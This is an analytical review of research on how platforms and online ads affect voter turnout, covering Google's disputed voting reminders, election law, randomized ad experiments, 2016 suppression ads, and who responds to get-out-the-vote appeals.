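Platforms regularly encourage people to vote. In September 2018, Google used its home-page logo to remind Americans to register (Detrick, 2018, *The Google Doodle for September 25th Is Reminding You to Vote*). *Civic Engagement and Internet Platforms* (2021) describes similar efforts by Facebook, Snapchat, Twitter and TikTok, based largely on what the companies themselves reported. Facebook claimed to have helped register more than four million Americans for the 2020 election.

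In one well-documented case of uneven display, Google users noticed on election day in 2024 that a search for where to vote for Kamala Harris could bring up a panel for finding a polling place, while the same search for Trump did not. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk spread the complaint on X. Google replied that the panel appeared because Harris is also the name of a county in Texas, and that it appeared for "Vance" for the same reason. JD Vance was Trump's running mate, so deliberate favoritism is unlikely. Google soon fixed the problem and said that very few people look for polling places this way. The effect on turnout, if any, was probably tiny, but the case shows that a platform can treat two sides differently without intending to.

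The most serious allegation of deliberate one-sided display comes from Robert Epstein, a psychologist who supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. Before the 2020 election, he recruited 733 people with varied political views in Arizona, Florida and North Carolina, and software on their computers recorded what Google and other companies showed them. According to his account in Senator Ron Johnson's *Senators Ask Google CEO to Explain Apparent Election-Related Disparities*, only the liberals in the panel received a voting reminder on Google's home page from 26 to 29 October, but everyone received it from midnight on the 29th until the end of election day.

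Epstein believes Google stopped because it had found out about his work. On the 29th he had sent material to a reporter at the New York Post, whose emails he says Google can read. Johnson and two other Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Mike Lee, wrote to Pichai about the allegation on 5 November and asked for an explanation.

If the recordings are accurate, such a complete split between liberals and conservatives is unlikely to be due to chance. But the letter does not report how many people on each side opened the home page, or whether the two groups differed in other ways, such as their browsers or account settings. Epstein says that the monitoring system became fully operational on 26 October, so the split appeared on the system's first day of full operation and disappeared after the fourth. Either a change by Google or an early fault in the monitoring could explain that. The timing is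 the letter's only evidence that Google reacted to the email.

Epstein's later accounts do not make clear when the reminders stopped. Epstein (2023), in *America's Digital Shield*, told a Senate subcommittee that Google stopped sending partisan reminders on the day of the senators' letter, a week after the date he had given earlier. Both dates could be right if Google resumed one-sided reminders after the election and then stopped them again. Epstein (2024), a statement to a Texas Senate committee also titled *America's Digital Shield*, links the letter to Georgia's runoff elections but does not say that the reminders stopped twice.

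He also told the Texas committee that Google was sending registration reminders to Democrats at two and a half times the rate for Republicans. The people in his panel were already registered to vote, so their screens could show whether Democrats saw more reminders, but not whether the reminders led anyone to register.

Google's denials are mostly general, and several predate the 2020 allegation. Pichai said in 2018 that the company had examined Epstein's earlier research on search results and found the method flawed, according to Government Technology's *Are Google Algorithms Steering Voters to the Left?*. In 2020, before the election, he wrote to senators that Google did not modify its products to promote a political viewpoint. Neither statement explains what Epstein recorded in October 2020.

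Independent criticism also mainly concerns the earlier research. In *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results* (Kruzel, 2019), outside experts examined Epstein's estimate that biased search results could have shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Clinton in 2016. The data came from 95 people, and the experts complained that the paper did not properly define bias or explain how it got from those searches to millions of votes. Epstein had also excluded Gmail users after finding less bias in their results, and suggested that Google might have identified them and deliberately shown them unbiased pages. He similarly interpreted the even distribution of reminders after 29 October 2020 as a sign that Google knew about the monitoring. If both biased and unbiased results can count as evidence of manipulation, the claim becomes very hard to disprove.

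Even if the display was one-sided, Epstein's estimates of its effect look too high. Creighton (2024) quotes his claim that an election-day reminder could easily give one candidate 450,000 more votes than the other. If the reminder had the direct effect measured in the 2010 Facebook experiment, and supporters were identified with 90% accuracy, it would have to reach about 144 million people, far more than have ever voted for one presidential candidate. Using the full spillover estimate would reduce the number to about 25 million, but that estimate comes from a message that showed people their friends' faces, which Google's home page doesn't do.

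### Which laws apply

As of 2026, the European Union has the more direct rules. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services could harm electoral processes, and to reduce the risks. This duty would cover a reminder that reached only one side, whether by design or because of a bug, so the law also covers accidents that Zittrain's definition leaves out. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. However, the Act does not specifically ban uneven reminders, and much depends on what companies disclose in their own assessments and to the independent auditors who check them.

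EU data protection law makes it harder to predict users' politics. It treats political opinions as sensitive data, which companies generally may not process without explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

No general federal law in the United States requires a platform to show its own voting reminders evenly. Quartz's *Five subtle ways Facebook could influence the US presidential election this fall* slightly oversimplified the law in 2016 when it called selective reminders "completely legal". Federal Election Commission rules exempt corporate get-out-the-vote drives from counting as campaign spending if, among other conditions, the company doesn't withhold help because of a person's party or candidate preference. A one-sided reminder could lose that exemption, and if the company coordinated it with a candidate, it could be an illegal corporate contribution. A company that acted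 alone would have a stronger defense, because the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision allows corporations to spend independently on elections.

A law requiring platforms to show voting reminders equally to both sides would face a constitutional challenge. Zittrain opposed such a law in 2014, arguing that the First Amendment protects companies' choices about how to present content, especially when nobody claims that the information is false. The Supreme Court strengthened that argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it said that a platform's choices in compiling a feed of other people's posts can be protected expression. Broadcasters have accepted duties to be even-handed in return for licenses to use the public airwaves, but online platforms don't need such licenses.

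Epstein told the Texas committee that he was preparing a complaint against Google to the Federal Election Commission. To prove a violation, a complainant would need to show who received the reminders and why, and Google holds most of that evidence.

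## Targeted advertising and turnout in 2016 and 2020

Advertisers can pay Facebook and other platforms to show a political message to one side only, selecting people by location, interests or an uploaded list of names. In 2016 some advertisers used this targeting to discourage people from voting. A large observational study of that campaign linked such ads to 17 points lower turnout in the group that advertisers targeted most. However, a large randomized experiment in the 2020 presidential campaign found that targeted ads changed turnout by less than half a percentage point.

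### Eight months of ads against Trump

Acronym, a left-leaning American nonprofit, spent $8.9 million in 2020 on ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. The ads ran on Facebook, Instagram and the advertising network Outbrain in five contested states: Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared turnout among the voters Acronym targeted with turnout in a random group from whom it withheld the ads for the whole campaign. Acronym designed the ads to change opinions of the candidates, so any effect on turnout was a by-product.

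Acronym wanted to reach people who might change their minds. Commercial data firms give each registered voter a "Trump support score" from 0 to 100, and Acronym chose people with scores between 30 and 70. It also looked for people who were moderately likely to vote and had below-average education or interest in politics. The researchers applied the same filters to both groups, so they remained comparable.

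Facebook found accounts for about 60% of the people on Acronym's list, and those people received an average of 754 ads each over eight months. The pollster Mark Mellman had complained that earlier advertising experiments were like testing whether potato chips are unhealthy by feeding people a single chip, but that criticism hardly applies here.

Acronym saved the list of people who were not to see the ads but lost most of the list of people who were. An employee happened to have kept the part covering less educated voters aged 18 to 55, so the analysis is limited to that group. It includes 1,711,547 people in the treatment group and 287,735 in the control group, but the results may not apply to older voters.

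On average, the campaign changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12. The true average effect is therefore probably within about 0.3 points of zero. The results varied somewhat with how much people leaned toward Trump:

| Trump support score | People | Effect on turnout (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 (Biden leaners) | 522,918 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| 40–50 | 485,371 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
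| 50–60 | 478,333 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 60–70 (Trump leaners) | 512,660 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include people Facebook could not find. The increase among Biden leaners is about two standard errors from zero. The decrease among Trump leaners is about one standard error from zero, which is weak evidence that the ads kept anyone at home. Aggarwal and colleagues rely mainly on the 0.7-point difference between the two groups. If the ads affected both groups equally, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 3.6% of the time.

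### How solid the difference is

That result is less secure than the p-value suggests. The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare registered Democrats with registered Republicans, but party registration was missing for 72% of the sample. They switched to the Trump support score in December 2020, before they had the final turnout data but after they had seen data on early voting. The pattern was also strongest in early votes, where the difference between Biden leaners and Trump leaners was 1.0 points. In votes cast on election day, it was 0.3 points in the opposite direction. Some Biden leaners may have voted sooner, which would not affect the election result.

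The comparison also uses only the two outer groups. When Aggarwal and colleagues tested for a steady trend across all four groups, their estimate was about 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Two later checks found no serious errors. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reran the original code on the original data and got the same results. They then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for groups in which a treatment works differently, and found larger and statistically significant effects, including for the average. They attribute this to the method and do not think it undermines the original findings. For the average effect, the simple comparison of randomly assigned groups is probably the better guide, since it needs fewer modeling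 choices. Aggarwal and colleagues also corrected five details in *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, including an error that had made the audience a million times too large. None of the corrections changes a conclusion.

If the estimates are exactly right, the margin formula gives how many votes Biden gained from changes in turnout. A Trump support score of about 35 means roughly 65% of the group would vote for Biden, so each extra voter adds only about 0.3 votes to his margin on average. Applying the formula to all four groups and scaling up to the 3.3 million people on Acronym's target list gives about 1,700 votes across five states. If everyone with a score below 50 voted for Biden and everyone above 50 for Trump, the total would be about 5,200. Biden won Arizona, the closest of the five, by 10,457 votes.

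This leaves out anyone who switched candidates. The researchers had no data on how people voted, so they could not tell how much the ads persuaded people. They also could not tell why some Trump leaners might have stayed home. The ads may have lowered their opinion of Trump, or only made them less keen to vote. If the ads lowered their opinion of him, the electorate changed partly because people had changed their minds, so persuasion and demobilization are hard to separate even in a randomized experiment.

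### Ads that discouraged voting in 2016

In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran covert influence campaigns, bought Facebook ads that told people not to vote, which Acronym's ads did not do. The agency presented some of its ads as the work of Black Americans and aimed them at users whose interests included Black history and the civil rights movement. The political communication researcher Young Mie Kim found that about two-thirds of the agency's ads between February and July 2016 seemed nonpolitical (Kim 2018). Kim suggests that these helped the agency find and recruit an audience. The ads that discouraged voting ran later, closer to the election.

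Trump's 2016 campaign marked some voters for "deterrence", according to internal data reported by the Miami Herald. Former employees of Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that worked for the campaign, regarded this as voter suppression. Such records show what advertisers intended, but not whether anyone stayed home as a result.

For *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026), Kim, Dahlke and colleagues used software that worked like an ad blocker but recorded ads instead of hiding them. Participants ran it for the six weeks before the 2016 election, and 10,441 of them also completed a survey. The sample resembled the American voting-age population. After the election, outside firms matched the participants to official voting records.

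Kim and colleagues improved on earlier research by recording the ads that appeared on each person's screen. Studies of Russian accounts on Twitter had mostly found no effect on attitudes or votes, but they had to guess who saw the messages and relied on people's own reports of what they thought or did. Kim and colleagues found that advertisers who had filed no reports with the federal authorities sent the most suppression ads to non-white people in "minority counties", where most residents are not white, within battleground states. This held after they accounted for income, education and party.

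Turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen at least one suppression ad and 67.75% among otherwise similar people who had seen none. The difference of 1.86 percentage points is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3.2.

### Were the two groups comparable?

Nobody assigned these ads at random, so the comparison depends on making the exposed and unexposed groups alike afterwards. Kim and colleagues used *entropy balancing*, which gives some unexposed people more weight and others less. For example, if 30% of the exposed people are under 30 but only 20% of the unexposed people are, young unexposed people get more weight until the shares match. The researchers balanced 35 characteristics at once, including race, income, party, candidate preference and voting history.

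Weighting can balance only measured characteristics, while randomization also balances unmeasured ones, apart from chance differences. Kim and colleagues argue that ads avoid one common problem because users do not choose which ads they see. But advertisers target users based on traits that may also be related to turnout. Someone who had grown disillusioned with both candidates in the fall of 2016 might have followed pages that put them in the audience for a third-party ad. That person would have been less likely to vote even without the ad. People who spend more time on Facebook also see more ads, and they may vote more or less often than other people.

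To check for such problems, the researchers calculated how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result, and judged one that strong unlikely. They also tested whether the 2016 ads appeared to affect turnout in 2012, before the ads ran, and reported that the finding passed this test. The test can reveal long-standing differences between the groups, but not a disillusionment that began in 2016.

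The estimate also depends on the method. When Kim and colleagues compared only pairs of people who were identical on all 35 characteristics, the gap was 5.7 points, three times as large. Few people had an exact match, so that estimate applies to a smaller and probably unusual part of the sample.

The results with other comparison groups are more troubling. The main group of unexposed people includes both people who saw ordinary political ads and people who saw no political ads. People who saw suppression ads voted less than those who saw only ordinary political ads, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their turnout also did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no political ads. Each of these comparisons uses fewer people, so it is less precise and could miss a real effect. But if suppression ads keep people from voting, those who saw them should vote less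 than people who saw no political ads, and the study has no clear evidence that they did.

People who saw ordinary political ads voted more than others. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that suppression ads work differently from other ads. But campaigns tend to advertise to people who are likely to vote, which could equally explain the difference. This targeting would raise turnout in the main comparison group and make suppression ads look more harmful than they were.

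The voting records also add some uncertainty. A participant missing from the records may not have voted, or may have voted under a slightly different name or address. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate which, so part of the turnout data is an estimate.

### What counted as suppression

Kim and colleagues counted four kinds of ad as voter suppression: calls to boycott the election, deception, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on the candidate of the recipient's own side. The main analysis combines all four. Many people would not call the last two suppression, because someone persuaded by a third-party ad still votes and criticizing a candidate is normal campaigning. Under this definition, an attack on Hillary Clinton could count as suppression if a Democrat saw it but not if a Republican did.

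The two studies can be compared because of the overlap with ordinary campaigning. According to the supplement to *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Acronym relied mainly on attacks on Trump, especially early in the year, so Trump leaners saw attacks on their own side's candidate. The randomized estimate of the effect on their turnout is −0.3 points, with a confidence interval of about −0.9 to +0.3. Dividing by 0.6 to allow for the people Facebook could not find makes the largest plausible drop about 1.5 points, after hundreds of ads. Kim and colleagues recorded 59,771 suppression ads, or fewer than six per survey participant if each one is a single viewing. It would be surprising if so few ads of this type lowered turnout by 1.86 points.

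Acronym's experiment did not test calls to boycott an election or false information about voting, which could be more powerful than the ads it did test. The 2016 estimate cannot show whether such messages are more powerful, because it combines all four kinds of ad. It also combines all undisclosed advertisers, so it does not isolate the effect of the Russian ads.

### The 17-point estimate

The study's largest figure is for non-white residents of minority counties in battleground states. Those who saw suppression ads had turnout 17.3 points lower than similar people who did not. Kim and colleagues note that the estimates for some subgroups are imprecise, but report that a more precise alternative analysis gave a similar pattern.

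Kim and colleagues also compared the exposed people in this group with unexposed white people in mostly white counties outside the battleground states, and found a gap of 14.2 points. Their media brief uses this figure, instead of 17.3, as evidence that the effect was "far more severe" among the people targeted. But the two groups differ in race and in where they live, as well as in whether they saw the ads. White turnout in 2016 was about 12 points higher than non-white turnout, so a gap of that size is weak evidence about the effect of advertising.

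Estimated turnout among exposed non-white residents was 17.3 points lower than among their unexposed neighbors, but only 14.2 points lower than in the white comparison group. If the two calculations are comparable, turnout among the unexposed neighbors was about three points higher than in the white group, the reverse of the national pattern. Part of the 17-point gap would then probably come from unusually high estimated turnout in a small group of unexposed people.

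The geographic results are similarly puzzling. Across the battleground states, people who saw suppression ads had turnout 5.8 points lower than people who didn't. By the study's definition, those states contain nearly 30% of Americans. If about 30% of the exposed people lived there, they would account for 1.7 of the 1.86 points in the national estimate, leaving almost no effect in the rest of the country. Advertisers may have saved their most effective messages for the battlegrounds, but it is at least as likely that the subgroup estimates reflect other differences between the people who saw the ads and those who didn't.

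### The 4.7 million missing votes

Kim and colleagues write that a drop of 1.86 points amounts to about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. That is 1.86% of 253 million, roughly the number of adults in the United States at the time, so they appear to have assumed that every adult saw a suppression ad. They also equate Clinton's two-point lead in the popular vote with 4.9 million votes, which implies a base of about 245 million people. But only about 137 million people voted, and her actual lead was 2.9 million.

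The number of lost votes should depend on how many people saw the ads:

votes lost = adults × share exposed × effect on those exposed

If one adult in five saw such an ad, an effect of 1.86 points would mean about 940,000 fewer votes. Entropy balancing, as used here, estimates the effect on the kind of people who were exposed, so there is no good basis for applying the estimate to everyone else. The total also does not show which candidate lost the votes. If the ads did not cause the whole difference in turnout, even 940,000 is too high.

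The paper's causal claims are more cautious than its vote total suggests. Its title says the ads "likely" decrease turnout, and it describes the average effect as small and advises caution in drawing causal conclusions from observational data.

### Taking the ads away

Young Mie Kim also worked on *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), a randomized study of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users recruited before the 2020 election. For a random part of each group, Meta replaced all political ads with nonpolitical ones in the last six weeks before the election. The Facebook users who kept their political ads saw an average of 23 a week.

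Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, overall or among Democrats or Republicans. In official records, turnout was 0.9 percentage points lower among Facebook users who kept the ads than among those whose ads were removed, but the standard error was 1.1 points, so an effect as large as 1.86 points cannot be excluded. The estimates based on self-reported turnout are more precise. The paper states that they rule out effects above "0.0069 percentage points", but this must be a proportion, equal to 0.69 points, because the Facebook experiment was designed to detect effects of about 1.5 points.

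The experiment is a better test of political advertising as a whole than of turnout suppression. Most presidential ads went to people who already supported the party that paid for them, and nearly half were for fundraising. A few hostile ads aimed at a small group could have affected that group's turnout without noticeably changing the average.

### Ads that ask people to register

If ads can keep people from voting, they might also get more people to vote. Registration looks like a promising target in Britain because it takes about five minutes online and an ad can link directly to the form. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (Unan, John and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomized trials aimed at groups with low registration rates.

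Before the 2019 general election, a civic organization showed Instagram and Snapchat ads to people aged 18 to 35 in some postal areas but not others. Before the 2021 English local elections, the researchers ran their own Facebook and Instagram campaign in areas with many young or ethnic-minority residents. Their messages tried to make registration seem easier, encouraged people to finish the process and mentioned what others in the community were doing. In a third trial, also in 2021, a housing organization aimed Facebook ads at individual members and supporters.

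The estimated effects on registration were −0.9, −2 and +0.1 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. In each trial, the confidence interval excluded increases above 2.3 points. The −2 estimate is weak evidence because the researchers could count only people who had also applied to vote by post, and lacked data for most of the areas.

The trials rule out a large effect on registration but not a small one. The 2019 ads drew 18,421 clicks in areas with roughly 440,000 young residents. If one click in ten had led to an extra registration, registration would have risen by about 0.4 percentage points, which the trial could not have detected. The campaign had done well by the usual measures of online advertising, with over two million views for about £8,000. Clicks are therefore a poor guide to whether an ad has changed who can vote, and clicks on Facebook's "I Voted" button were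 similarly unreliable as a measure of who had voted.

Other experiments point to small or conditional effects. Unan and colleagues cite an American trial in which ads aimed at young adults raised turnout only in competitive districts, and another that found no average effect but some increase when the message suited the audience and the election. In *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested pro-Democratic ads in Florida's 2018 elections and found very small effects, although people saw the ads more than 1.1 million times.

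### What size of effect is credible

A long, well-funded ad campaign in a presidential election is unlikely to change average turnout by more than about a third of a percentage point. The effect could plausibly differ by up to about one point between supporters of the two sides, though the evidence is thin. Facebook's unpaid election-day messages had effects of a similar size.

The range of plausible effects is wider for ads that openly discourage voting, because nobody has tested them in a randomized experiment, and doing so would be hard to justify. An effect of a fraction of a percentage point among people who see the ads would fit the other evidence. The estimate of 1.86 points is possible but probably too high. An effect of 17 points is very hard to believe, since a canvasser's visit changed turnout by one point in the experiments that Enos and Fowler cite.

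The choice among these figures matters a great deal in a close state. Trump won Michigan in 2016 by 10,704 votes. Suppose that 90% of the people who saw suppression ads there would have voted for Clinton. To account for the whole margin by lowering turnout, the ads would have had to reach:

- about 77,000 people if the effect is 17.3 points,
- about 720,000 people if it is 1.86 points,
- about 2.7 million people if it is half a point.

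Michigan had only about a million Black adults, so ads aimed at them alone could not have decided the state if the effect was half a point. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that Russia's Facebook ads, which cost about $150,000, changed the 2016 result through turnout. At Acronym's rate of $4.46 per person reached, that sum would cover about 34,000 people nationwide. The Russian agency also published unpaid posts, and it could have reached many more people by showing each of them only a few ads, but a few ads would presumably have less effect than the hundreds Acronym showed each person.

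Ads, like voting reminders, may have more effect in lower-profile votes than in a presidential election, and the margins in those votes are usually smaller in absolute numbers. But the registration ads also had no detectable effect in the British local elections of 2021, which were closer to that kind of vote.

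## Who responds to appeals to vote

An appeal to vote can change the mix of people who vote even if everyone eligible receives the same one, because some kinds of people are more likely than others to open the letter, answer the door and act on what they hear. Even if everyone responded equally, the mix would still change, because the new voters would resemble the eligible body as a whole, unlike the people who already vote.

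### People near the threshold

Arceneaux and Nickerson (2009), in *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?*, argued that mobilization works only on people who are nearly indifferent between voting and staying home. People who are certain to vote will do so without a visit, and a visit is far from enough to persuade people with no interest in the election.

An election's *salience*, the amount of general interest it attracts, affects which people are nearly indifferent about voting. In a presidential election, habitual voters have already decided to vote, but casual voters have heard enough about the contest that a canvasser's visit may persuade them. In a quiet local election, casual voters are very unlikely to vote, but a visit can prompt habitual voters who might otherwise forget. Casual voters should therefore respond to visits mainly in high-turnout elections. Arceneaux and Nickerson reanalyzed 11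 randomized experiments on door-to-door canvassing, and the results fit this prediction.

Malhotra, Michelson and colleagues (2011), in *Text Messages as Mobilization Tools*, tested text-message reminders to vote in San Mateo County, California. The day before the November 2009 local elections, in which 28% of registered voters took part, they sent a reminder to 7,030 randomly chosen cell phones and nothing to another 7,030. They ran a similar experiment in the June 2010 primary, which had contested races for governor and senator. The messages raised turnout by 0.7 to 0.9 points on average. In the local elections, nearly all the effect came from habitual voters, whose turnout rose by about 16 points. In the primary, turnout rose among casual voters but not significantly among high-propensity voters.

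The 16-point figure is probably imprecise, because if habitual voters produced almost the whole average effect, they could have made up only about one in twenty of the people in the experiment. Malhotra and colleagues also acknowledge that two elections differ in many ways besides salience.

A phone experiment before a special election for a state legislature gave a similar result. The previous vote for the seat had ended in a tie, and callers told some people about this while giving others only a reminder. *Five Studies on the Causes and Consequences of Voter Turnout* (Fowler, 2013) reports that hearing about the tie raised turnout by 18.5 percentage points among people who had voted in at least three of the last nine elections, and had no effect on the rest. The sample was small, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than the exact size of the effect.

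### The evidence that appeals favor regular voters

A 2014 study by Enos, Fowler and Lynn Vavreck pooled 24 experiments on a total of 1.2 million voters to test whether appeals to vote narrow the turnout gap between people who are more and less likely to vote, as many campaigners assumed.

Fowler's dissertation contains an earlier version with 26 treatments and explains the method. The researchers used turnout in the control group to estimate how likely each person was to vote, based on age, past voting and other details in public records. They then tested whether the appeal's effect rose or fell with that likelihood. Using a single scale avoids the common problem of finding differences by chance when comparing dozens of subgroups.

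Their main example is the "Neighbors" letter, which other researchers had sent to registered voters before a Michigan primary in 2006. In it, the researchers showed recipients whether people in their neighborhood had voted in the past and threatened to tell the neighbors whether the recipients voted this time. Average turnout rose by 8 percentage points, a very large effect for a piece of mail. It rose by only about 2 points among the people least likely to vote and by nearly 12 among those most likely to.

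Most of the other treatments had more even effects. In the dissertation, the effect rose with propensity to vote in 18 of the 26 treatments, significantly in nine, and fell significantly in two. In the pooled data, an appeal raised turnout by 2.5 points for a person two standard deviations below average propensity, 3.3 points for a person of average propensity and 4.1 points for a person two standard deviations above.

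People with a high propensity to vote are easier to reach, which may explain part of the difference. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, callers reached about 34% of people with average propensity, and that rate rose by 12 points with each additional standard deviation of propensity. Door-to-door canvassers reached 31% of people with average propensity, and their rate rose by 5 points per standard deviation.

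In survey data from 2008, people one standard deviation higher in propensity to vote had about $6,000 more in family income and were 6 percentage points more likely to have a college degree. They were also somewhat more conservative on most issues, though more liberal on abortion.

The pooled estimate relies heavily on the Michigan primary, where four mailings, including the "Neighbors" letter, went to nearly half of all the people who received an appeal. The mailing list included only people who had voted in the 2004 general election, so its "low-propensity" members were occasional voters, not people who never vote. Fowler and his co-authors pooled only treatments that had significantly raised average turnout.

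### Larger effects at the top, smaller inequality

Fowler treats an appeal as neutral if it raises everyone's turnout by the same number of percentage points. In *Do get-out-the-vote interventions really increase turnout inequality?*, Tomas-Valiente, Cinar and colleagues (2025) argue that this confuses differential mobilization with *turnout inequality*, the over-representation of high-propensity citizens among voters. They illustrate the point with an appeal that raises turnout by exactly 6 points in every group.

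| Voting propensity | Share of eligible citizens | Turnout without appeal | Share of voters without appeal | Turnout with appeal | Share of voters with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 50% | 10% | 16.7% | 16% | 22.2% |
| 20–40% | 20% | 30% | 20.0% | 36% | 20.0% |
| 40–60% | 15% | 50% | 25.0% | 56% | 23.3% |
| 60–80% | 10% | 70% | 23.3% | 76% | 21.1% |
| 80–100% | 5% | 90% | 15.0% | 96% | 13.3% |

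Suppose that 300 of 1,000 eligible citizens vote without the appeal, and 50 of those voters come from the lowest group. The appeal brings out 60 more people, half of them from the lowest group because half of all citizens are in it. That group now casts 80 of the 360 votes, which raises its share from 16.7% to 22.2%.

There is no differential mobilization here, since the effect is 6 points everywhere, but turnout inequality falls. In general, a group's share of the voters rises if its turnout grows by a larger proportion than overall turnout does:

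Δt ÷ t (in the group) > Δt ÷ t (overall)

Turnout grows by 60% (6 ÷ 10) in the lowest group, about 7% in the highest group, and 20% (6 ÷ 30) overall.

Tomas-Valiente and colleagues measure inequality in turnout with a single number, adapted from the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes. They rank all eligible citizens from the lowest propensity to vote to the highest and add up the share of votes cast along the ranking. In the table, the bottom 50% of citizens cast 16.7% of the votes and the bottom 70% cast 36.7%. If voters had the same mix of propensities as citizens, the bottom 50% would cast 50% of the votes and the *turnout Gini* would be 0. The further the actual distribution is from this, the higher the turnout Gini. The appeal in the table lowers it from 0.423 to 0.353.

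Inequality in turnout can fall even if the appeal works better on regular voters. Suppose the effect is 2 points in the lowest group and rises in steps to 4 points in the highest. The Gini still falls, from 0.423 to 0.401, because 2 points is a large gain for a group that started at 10%. The Gini rises only if the effect favors regular voters more strongly. For example, an appeal that had no effect on people with a voting propensity below 40% and a 5-point effect on those above it would raise the Gini to 0.437.

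The same appeal can also reduce inequality in turnout in one population and increase it in another. Tomas-Valiente and colleagues consider an appeal that works mostly on people with about a 50% chance of voting. If nearly everyone else votes regularly, these people are among the least likely to vote, so mobilizing them reduces inequality. If nearly everyone else seldom votes, they are among the most likely, so mobilizing them increases it.

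By this test, the "Neighbors" letter probably made the people who voted more like the people on the mailing list, which reverses the usual conclusion about it. Fowler reports that recipients had an average propensity to vote of 30%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The letter raised turnout by an estimated 6.4 points among people one standard deviation below the average and 9.6 points among people one standard deviation above. This widened the gap in percentage points, but turnout grew proportionally more in the first group, by about 38% (from 17%), compared with 22% (from 43%) in the second.

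The result of a vote depends more on each group's share of voters than on the percentage-point gap in turnout. But a change in shares affects the result only if high- and low-propensity people want different things, and the turnout Gini doesn't measure opinions.

### What happened in 122 experiments

Tomas-Valiente and colleagues also analyzed far more data than the 2014 study. They compiled a list of about 400 field experiments, wrote to 68 researchers for missing data, and obtained individual records for 122 experiments with 256 treatments. For each experiment, they sorted people into five groups by propensity to vote and estimated the effect in each group. The 2014 study fitted a straight line, which cannot show an effect that peaks at middling propensities.

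The effect was largest among people with an intermediate propensity to vote, who best combined ease of contact with responsiveness. High-propensity people were the easiest to contact but responded least when contacted. This pattern appeared only in the United States, where contact depended more strongly on propensity than elsewhere.

In the 2025 analysis, appeals reduced turnout inequality on average. The reduction was larger for more effective appeals, outside the United States, and in places where inequality had been higher. Fowler had found that the most effective treatments favored high-propensity people the most. Both findings can be true, because an appeal that raises turnout a lot can add more percentage points among regular voters and still bring in enough occasional voters to make the electorate more representative. The 2025 analysis is the better guide to how appeals usually change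 who votes, because it covers about ten times as many treatments.

Tomas-Valiente and colleagues found no difference between high- and low-salience elections, which gives less support to the idea that salience matters. Fowler, however, found that appeals favored high-propensity people most in low-salience elections. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because both analyses estimate people's propensity to vote in the particular election. Someone who always votes for president might have a propensity of 95% in a presidential year and 50% in a local contest. If appeals always work best near 50%, they will work best on different people in the two elections, as Arceneaux and Nickerson predicted, but the graph of effect against propensity will look the same.

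### Text messages in Finland and Sweden

Nordic experiments have generally found the largest effects among people who seldom vote. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (Hirvonen, Lassander and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Finland's first county elections, held in January 2022. Young Finns vote much less than older ones, so the researchers included only people aged 18 to 29. They randomly chose which of the 51,101 participants would receive a nonpartisan text reminder.

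The reminder raised turnout by about 0.9 points, from 30.9% in the control group, and neutral wording worked best. It mainly mobilized people who were unlikely to vote, which reduced inequality in turnout among the young. The effect was largest among people who were interested in voting but belonged to groups with low turnout.

Overall turnout in these low-salience elections was 47.5%, so the original threshold argument would have predicted a response mainly from habitual voters. Automatic registration may help explain why that did not happen, because Finnish lists of registered voters include the least engaged citizens, many of whom American lists leave out. A text message also arrives whether or not anyone is home. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Swedish party canvassers had a similar result when they visited people at home before the 2014 European elections. According to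 *Door-to-door canvassing in the European elections*, a visit raised turnout by 3.6 points, entirely among occasional and first-time voters.

Hirvonen and colleagues also found that the spillover to other members of recipients' households was more than 100% of the direct effect, compared with 30 to 60% in earlier experiments. It reduced inequality among older voters too, although none of them were in the target group. A spillover that large is possible if the message starts a conversation at home that persuades someone other than the recipient. But a ratio of two small estimates can easily be too high, and the researchers could find phone numbers for only about 18% of the young people on the register.

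A much larger Swedish trial found smaller effects. Lindgren, Nyman and Oskarsson (2025, *Examining Voting Spillover Effects of Text Message Reminders*) texted 250,000 people before the 2019 European Parliament election and compared them with nearly three million others. Turnout rose by 0.3 percentage points, and by about twice as much among people who were less than 40% likely to vote. About half of the effect seemed to spill over to other household members, though this estimate was not statistically significant. The texts did not affect turnout among recipients' colleagues.

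Unexpectedly, the message seems to have kept some people at home. For each person in a household who got the message, members who did not get it and had propensities below 40% became about 0.45 points less likely to vote. The decline came entirely from messages sent at noon. Lindgren and colleagues suggest that these messages prompted committed voters to vote early and alone instead of taking their families along on election day. They had no data on early voting and describe the explanation as speculative. If it is right, a neutral reminder can lead one person to vote while making others in the same home less likely to do so.

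### When both sides mobilize

Most mobilization experiments take place in low-salience elections, where effects are easier to detect, according to *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*. They also usually test a single contact, but Enos and Fowler estimate that an average citizen in a contested state in 2012 received 7 to 10 phone calls, one or two pieces of mail and one or two visits from the presidential campaigns.

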